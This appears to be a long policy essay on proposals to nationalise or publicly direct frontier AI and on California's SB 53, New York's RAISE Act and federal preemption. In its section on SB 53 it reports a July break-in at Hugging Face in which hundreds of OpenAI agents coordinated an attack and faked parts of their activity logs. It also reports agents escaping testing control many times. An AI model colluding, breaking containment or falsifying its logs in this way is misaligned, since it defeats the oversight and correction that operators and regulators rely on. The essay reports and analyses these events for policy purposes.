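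A common reply to fears about government control is that private control is just as dangerous and less accountable. A company's leaders are closer to the training process than any general, so they are better placed to plant a secret loyalty. Nobody elects them, and the First Amendment, which protected Anthropic against the government, does not restrict private companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup.

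The reply shows that leaving AI to companies is no protection in itself, but companies and governments pose different dangers. A government already has an army and a police force, and its need for human cooperation is one of the main restraints on it. A company would have to acquire such force or take over someone else's, and a government could still stop it while it tried. Only a government's own courts, legislature and voters can stop a government without force. They had mixed success in this case: Judge Lin blocked the president's directive within a month, but the designation under the 2018 law took effect without a prior hearing and has remained in force since March.

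Those institutions also cannot check what they never see, and the Pentagon has an interest in not finding fault with itself. The kind of independent inspection that the coup report recommends would therefore need inspectors who have security clearances, answer to Congress or a court, and have a right to see the records of what the military asks its models to do.

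## Proposals for public ownership or a single national AI project

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the company would still have owned Claude and trained its next version. Some people want the government to take over some or all of the ownership and training of AI models. Their proposals range from a single national project to a small public shareholding in each company. They differ on who would hold the model weights, who would decide what to train and release, and what would happen to existing AI companies.

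Hard nationalisation means the government owns AI companies. Under soft nationalisation, private investors keep most of the shares, and the government directs the companies through contracts, minority stakes and rules. Neither would by itself give the government control over how a model behaves.

### One government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known prediction of a national project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected officials to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes his plan as a formally voluntary consortium of AI laboratories and cloud companies that the government would organise for national security.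 The model weights would be kept in secure facilities, and officials would make the final decisions on training and release. The companies would continue as contractors, like Lockheed Martin, which builds fighter jets for the Pentagon.

Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Despite the name, the commission mainly wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would leave most of the work to the private sector.

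The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* describes a project aimed at safety rather than speed. The leading AI developers would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and agree on shared safety rules. Their staff would help build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.

A government project could become the only frontier AI project even if the government didn't buy out its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve the best chips for the government project, so that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could do this without Congress.

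### Seizing the companies or buying them

In May 2026 two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) sets out their three reasons in *Who should own AI?*. First, advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, so the state should control it as it does nuclear technology. Second, a handful of companies could turn their economic power into political power. Third, the public has a claim on the profits because it paid for decades of research and produced the data the models learn from.

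Khanna replies that "AI" covers too many things for one policy. The argument about catastrophic risk applies to frontier models, but much less to chip factories and hardly at all to the thousands of companies that build products on the models. Even for frontier models, he expects public ownership to produce slower and less capable, though perhaps safer, AI.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich people should not hold. Some readers took this for a bailout plan, which Ackerman (2026) rejected in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He sees nationalization as a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

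US law makes it hard for the government to take over private AI companies. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Jackson set out his framework for presidential power in that case.

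Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their late-2026 valuations would cost about $2.6 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. myMotherLode's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in October 2026. Anthropic went public in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. The combined price would not include the AI divisions of Google or Meta, which would be hard to separate from the rest of those companies.

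A market crash would lower the price of buying AI companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, proposed that the government nationalize the two companies if investors rejected them. So far, investors have backed Anthropic.

### Safety rules for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features to make a centralised government AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should pursue one.

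The first is a system for getting bad news to the people in charge. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and also whenever they had increased the effective computing behind a model by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous abilities. Companies already use similar triggers, and OpenAI's was the strictest, with new tests at every doubling. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, the messaging system American officials have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative.

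The second feature is a way to stop the project. Either the technical staff or the leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project could continue past fixed checkpoints only after somebody had made a positive case that the next stage was safe. The third is a board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. The fourth is internal auditors and a separate team that would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.

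The other three deal with longer-term problems. A geopolitics division would follow rival countries' progress and plan for events such as the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to check compliance with a future international agreement, such as limits built into chips. The board would set limits on how far AI systems could run the project's research.

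The board matters most, because reports and audits achieve little unless somebody can act on them. But a president might dismiss board members who refused to approve a model, as President Trump dismissed a member of the nuclear commission in 2025. If Congress created the project to beat China, everyone involved would also be under pressure to treat an ambiguous test result as permission to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this danger and wants the project's leaders to stay willing to give up the race if they cannot build AGI safely.

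### A partnership with allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes sharing the project with other democracies and with AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership that would train frontier models at a cluster in the United States, which American security agencies would guard. People in member countries could send requests to the partnership's servers, or the partnership could transfer the models' weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, where inspectors would watch for unauthorised copying.

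The US government would make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The partnership would start with one pilot model and expand if that went well. Private companies could still develop AI, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the partnership. Other buyers would get those chips a generation later. A company could join, build smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models.

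Belfield ranks this partnership, private companies and a purely national project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: it can keep its models from being stolen | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it deploys a system only after rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
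| Non-adversarial: it avoids a race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse: those who run it are unlikely to use it against others' rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible: it could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The national project is the most secure option because a state can vet staff and guard buildings more strictly than a company can. But it is the worst at keeping peace and preventing misuse, because one government would hold all the power and other countries might expect it to use that power against them. The allied project is better at both because a country planning a surprise attack would have to hide it from its partners.

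If all seven criteria mattered equally, private companies and a national project would tie with 16 points each, against 10 for the allies. But these are Belfield's own judgments, and ranks don't show how large the gaps are. The last criterion could outweigh all the others, since a project that never starts can't deliver any other benefits. Allies would also have to trust the US government. After the June export order, several European politicians wanted AI that the US could not switch off, but Belfield's partnership would keep the main cluster in the US.

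Allies have some leverage, because the most advanced chips depend on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Belfield's model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the US gets first access. He concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

### Public models beside private ones

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposes that the government build its own data centres, hire its own experts and train its own models, while existing companies stay private. The government would own the weights of its models and decide whether to release them. Companies would decide whether to release theirs.

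Some proposals for public ownership would also regulate private AI companies like public utilities. One rule would make companies separate parts of their business, as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal they carried. Google, which designs chips, rents out computing and develops models, might have to separate these activities. Another rule would make chipmakers, cloud companies and developers serve all customers on equal terms. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have kept its two limits on military use by applying them to every customer. But it could not have reserved Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners unless the rule had an exception for safety.

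Sitaraman and Pascal mainly argue that the government should not depend on a few suppliers. They cite Elon Musk, who refused to let Ukraine use his Starlink satellites for an attack. With a capable model of its own, the Pentagon would have had less reason to fight Anthropic over contract terms. But it would also have had no outside supplier to object if it used that model for surveillance. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge the government's record of spying on civil rights leaders, and want strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

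The plan depends on people the government may be unable to hire. Sitaraman and Pascal expect "mission-driven" public employees to cost less than contractors. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, answers that AI has no such affordable staff, because AI developers pay their staff far more than most taxpayers would think reasonable. The sums Congress was considering at the time were also small. The Energy Department had asked for $455 million for its AI initiative, which is not enough to build a frontier cluster. A public model some way behind the frontier could still be useful for safety research and secret work, but the government would still need the best private models.

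Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, also objects to the utility rules. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board that set airline routes and fares. Kahn found that the board was protecting existing airlines from competitors and helped to abolish it. His example is a good warning against letting officials decide who may enter a market, but it applies less well to a rule that makes a dominant cloud company serve its rivals, because that rule is meant to help newcomers.

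### Direction without ownership

The government can also gradually take over more of the companies' decisions while leaving them formally private. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins this way, with subsidies, contracts, export controls and vetoes, and that in this sense it has already begun. The government could, for example, decide who may buy a model, vet a company's staff, classify its research and put officials on its board.

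Under soft nationalisation, the company keeps the weights and usually decides what to train. The government has more say over release, as it did with GPT-5.6. It sometimes affects research too, as when officials asked developers to pause work that could help break encryption. Investors keep their shares, though these may be worth less.

This proposal is the most likely to be adopted, because it has no large upfront cost and officials can stop once they have what they want. That could change if they became convinced that superintelligence was close. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the former laboratory engineer jhallard, points out that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite any law in its way. But jhallard doubts that a takeover would go well, because the Defense Production Act was developed around steel and ships, and seizing an AI laboratory is much more likely to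 break it.

### Public shares in private companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares and could use the income for payments to citizens and for healthcare, education and housing. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), the government would also get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered harmful. The companies would still own the weights, but with half the votes the government could stop a training run or a release.

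*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a Cato Institute article (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), cites a legal scholar's view that the proposed tax is confiscation under another name and would probably violate the Fifth Amendment. A court would have to decide whether such a large levy on so few companies counts as a tax.

Other proposals would give the public money without much control. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that in July Sam Altman suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund. When TIME asked President Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not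 include a board seat.

In October, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a fund inside the company, subject to shareholders' approval. The government would have no say in the fund. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by another 50% above a baseline. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that the companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries.

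At the valuations above, 5% stakes in both companies would together be worth about $130 billion, or roughly $380 for each American. If a fund paid out 4% of that value a year, each person would receive only about $15 annually.

The control a stake gives the government depends more on its terms than on its size. The government's stake in U.S. Steel is a "golden share", a special share with veto rights, and Thierer reports that the Trump administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

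Any stake also gives the regulator a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Huddleston and DeHaven fear that officials would hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the share price, or would steer contracts towards companies the government partly owned. If a fund held 5% of Anthropic, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the fund almost $9 billion, nearly 900 times the yearly budget Congress has given the federal testing centre. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, noticed the same conflict in the senator's plans, since Sanders also wants to halt the construction of AI data centres, which would reduce the value of the shares he wants the public to own.

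Kalash would separate the two roles. An independent fund would hold the shares with few or no voting rights, and the companies would get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or safety rules. This would remove most opportunities for political interference, but the Treasury would still have an interest in a high share price. The government would also give up any control over the models, so a passive stake would share profits without improving safety.

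### The Manhattan Project then and now

Supporters of a national project often invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Energy Department has called for a "new Manhattan Project" on AI. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues from the left that the original is instead a warning about what happens when a state conscripts science.

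Funding is the easiest part of the Manhattan Project to match. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* puts the project's cost at around $30 billion in today's dollars. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of national output, a share that would now be roughly $125 billion. Investors in Stargate, a private data-centre venture for OpenAI, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The US government could afford a project on that scale, but companies are already paying for AI, whereas nobody else would have paid for the bomb in 1942.

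The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. Those two sites accounted for more than 80% of the project's spending, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for about 4%. Similarly, most AI spending goes to chips, buildings and power, which a government can buy, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ only several thousand people.

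In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues against nationalisation. According to TBPN Digest's 2026 piece of the same title, he says that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. Recruiting top researchers would be difficult because they earn tens of millions of dollars, far above the federal pay limit. The government could avoid that limit by leaving researchers on company payrolls, as Aschenbrenner and Belfield both intend, but it would be harder to spare them the working conditions of a national project.

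Belfield says protection against foreign spies might require staff to be citizens, give investigators details of their finances and sex lives, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He expects this to slow research and drive people away. The citizenship requirement alone would be a serious problem, because AI companies employ many foreigners, including those the June export order shut out of Anthropic's newest models.

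Secrecy did not work very well for the Manhattan Project. The government hid the project from most of the Cabinet and Congress, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to Moscow four years before the first Soviet test. A national AI project would start with much less to hide, since researchers have already published many of the methods and satellites can photograph data centres of the size it would need.

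The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and a national AI project today is who has the expertise. In 1942 the leading nuclear physicists worked at universities, several of them were refugees from fascism, and no industry was competing for them. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Frontier AI developers have customers, investors and trade secrets, and they know more about their models than any official does. A government project today would have to persuade these companies to cooperate or dismantle them.

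### One vault or several

Security is the best argument for a central project. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could count on stopping criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone foreign intelligence services. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's view that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

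Sitaraman and Pascal think the government is generally good at guarding dangerous things. It has kept others from taking its nuclear weapons, but model weights are files, and it has a worse record of protecting files. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

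A single project would leave fewer copies of the weights to steal and fewer teams that could lose control of a model, but it would also depend on one team's judgment. Belfield concedes that going from about four frontier projects to one would reduce the variety of approaches, and other companies can catch mistakes, as Amazon did with Fable 5. The government could get much of the security benefit by requiring every frontier developer to reach a higher level of security and helping them do so. Belfield thinks companies will not adopt the strictest measures unless their competitors have to as well, and a law could require those measures of every company without changing who owns them.

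### Racing companies and racing countries

AI companies hurry because the first to release a better model wins customers. A single American project would end that race within the United States and could in principle use any lead over foreign rivals for testing. Whether it did so would depend on how its leaders saw China.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A country would race because the winner might gain a lasting military advantage, but that prospect also gives a rival reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. The winner would also have to keep control of the system it had built, and then stop a few people at home from using it to take power. If a country had an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers in turn, it would have about a 51% chance of getting past them all.

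The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to stop such a project. Its scientists set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but the project continued.

A national project may also be less necessary than its supporters think. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that advanced AI may be more like an ingredient in thousands of products than like a single weapon. Armies buy many such ingredients and keep secret only what they make from them. The argument fails if one model could by itself give its owner a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects.

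### The public's claim

Voters did not choose the people who run AI companies and cannot remove them. Sitaraman and Pascal think public employees should be the first to deal with a dangerous AI system, because they answer to Congress, courts and the press and have no profit to protect. Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he did not expect it, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

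Opponents answer that the government could use the technology against the public. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that "Central Government AI" would be a tool for censorship and surveillance, as Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'* reports. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy", and cites the Vietnam War as an example of what the US can do abroad when too little restrains it. A central project would also give anyone planning an AI-enabled coup a single place to make AI secretly loyal to them.

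The public can receive a share of AI profits and have a say in the rules without owning the technology. Thierer, who opposes every form of nationalisation, accepts that broad-based taxes and general regulations could address many of the same concerns. The democratic argument is particularly weak for a secret national project, because voters cannot judge a programme they do not know about. For democratic oversight of such a project, Congress would have to give its board the power to refuse a training run, and give some members of Congress the right to see why the board had allowed one.

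## California, New York and the attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but California and New York have. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both laws require developers to publish how they handle the worst risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but neither requires them to get permission before releasing a model. The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or preempt, such state laws.

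### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights.

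SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these plans, so a company can comply by promising little and doing it. The big developers were already publishing plans voluntarily. The law mainly made it illegal for them to ignore those plans, which also gave them a reason to promise less.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. Roughly every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A rule that covered only public releases would miss that internal use. But Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly filings could become a formality, because companies must send them even when nothing has changed.

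Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An incident counts if someone has died or been injured because a developer lost control of a model or of its weights, or if a catastrophic risk has come true. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, as in the FRONTIER Act. Even if no one is harmed, an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

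According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definitions of some types of incident to require actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company in the "large" category, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

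SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, though private parties cannot sue over other violations. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the protection covers only employees in critical safety roles, which leaves out freelancers, board members and thousands of other staff. For example, a contractor who saw AI agents leaving a test environment would have to rely on other laws for protection.

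### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* says the two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, so a San Francisco company cannot avoid it by having no office in New York.

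New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Its 24-hour deadline for urgent dangers is similar to California's. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Employees can also use New York's general whistleblower law, which has protected contractors and former staff since 2022.

The larger difference is that New York has set up an office to oversee large AI developers. The office is part of the state's financial regulator, can write rules and must report every year. Large developers must register with it by January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' safety plans. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the federal testing centre's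 annual funding from Congress, though the money may have to last several years. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent safety audits.

### The break-in that California did not count

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, and at a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

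The category for deceptive models might have applied, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not to deceive. But the law also requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and that phrase is too vague to settle whether the category applied.

A law that requires reports mostly for deaths and injuries will miss incidents that could help prevent them. California requires incidents to be reported, but its definition of an incident left out the largest known case. The practices that federal agencies published in October have a more useful definition, which includes near misses and uninstructed actions that break an agent's limits. But the practices are voluntary, and there is no federal duty to report.

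California also knows little about whether companies are obeying the rest of the law. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It pointed out that SB 53 includes no systematic checks, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

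Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI also opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

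Newsom signed two laws in September that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Nine days later he gave a group of experts two months to recommend stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas the group was to consider, including permanent outside inspectors at AI companies, a tested shutdown switch and a definition of incidents that covers the Hugging Face case. Most of these ideas would require legislation.

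### Suing under older laws

States can sue AI companies without relying on AI laws. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The claims he announced are based on state public nuisance and unfair business practice laws, not SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

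Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing, but the state has learned little about those incidents. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more, so the lawsuit has some value even if the state loses.

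Eight other states, most of them with Republican attorneys general, had sued OpenAI in October. Their main complaint was that ChatGPT harms children and misleads customers, but some also cited the break-in. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Such an order would go further than anything in SB 53, and it would be hard to defend because a judge in Little Rock would be deciding what a San Francisco company may do in data centres across the country.

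### Three ways to override a state

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws by including a ten-year moratorium on them in a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt later that year also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that party leaders then hoped to attach preemption of state laws to a set of children's online safety bills.

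President Trump meanwhile tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that is not for building networks.

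The Justice Department had its task force by January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in the spring that the Commerce Department's list had stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado's 2024 law concerned AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

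The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had decided the cases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lawsuit can therefore change a state's policy even if no court tests its legal theory.

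The White House also asked Congress to pass a law. Its March 2026 framework said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and could decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

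The first detailed bill came in June from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act. Their 269-page draft would have let states regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that both the limits on states and the new duties for developers would have ended after three years.

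The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and laws made by Congress override state law. The clause does not cover executive orders, so although President Trump can use one to make the Justice Department sue California, he cannot use one to release OpenAI from a duty that California has imposed.

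Congress can override state laws by saying so in a statute. Even without such a statement, a federal law can override a state law if a company cannot obey both, if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or if federal rules leave no room for state ones. An agency's rules can sometimes override state law too, but only where Congress has given the agency the power to make them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that the Federal Trade Commission has no power to override state AI laws.

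A federal law that only bans state legislation might be unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws. To preempt state law, a federal statute must regulate private parties, for instance by giving companies a right to operate free of certain state rules. The FRONTIER Act fits this requirement better than the ten-year moratorium did, because it replaces developers' state duties with federal ones.

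Without a new statute, the task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. One argument is that a state may not burden commerce between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs although nearly all of the affected farms were outside California. Another argument is that forced disclosure violates free speech or destroys trade secrets. xAI made a similar argument against a different California law, which covers training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets as long as they keep the full text for five years.

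The threat to withhold broadband money has a similar weakness, because Congress decides what states must do to receive federal grants, and a president can add a condition only if the statute allows it. Even so, a state that needs the money may change its law rather than spend years in court.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer. The developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

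Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" overall, thinks this is a serious gap. He expects unlicensed evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome reviews. He prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on two points, because under the draft, evaluators would work with a developer continuously and have clearer rights to information.

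The draft would also change who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an order directly. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi's blog post collecting experts' reactions, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI on how hard that would be. The department would have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would give the department's opinion no special weight and would have to consider the harm to the developer.

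Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Calvin reads another clause as stopping states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, a dangerous model could become harder to stop than it is now. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, accused Anthropic of contradicting itself. In June the company had said Congress should override state law only with rules at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and Bores considers the draft weaker.

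Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the text was an early translation of the June proposals. thezvi quotes his answers at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law unless it limits regulation somewhere. He said the power to stop models was large enough to need protection against abuse, though the bar should not be so high that nobody could ever use it.

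Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved, because it lost two models in June to a letter that no court reviewed. Asking a court first need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day. The restrictions on what the judge may consider are harder to defend, and so is a ban on state court orders in a bill that makes federal ones difficult to get. The draft improves on SB 53 in one respect. According to Cimino, a developer would have to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems, even if nobody was hurt.

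### What the elections changed

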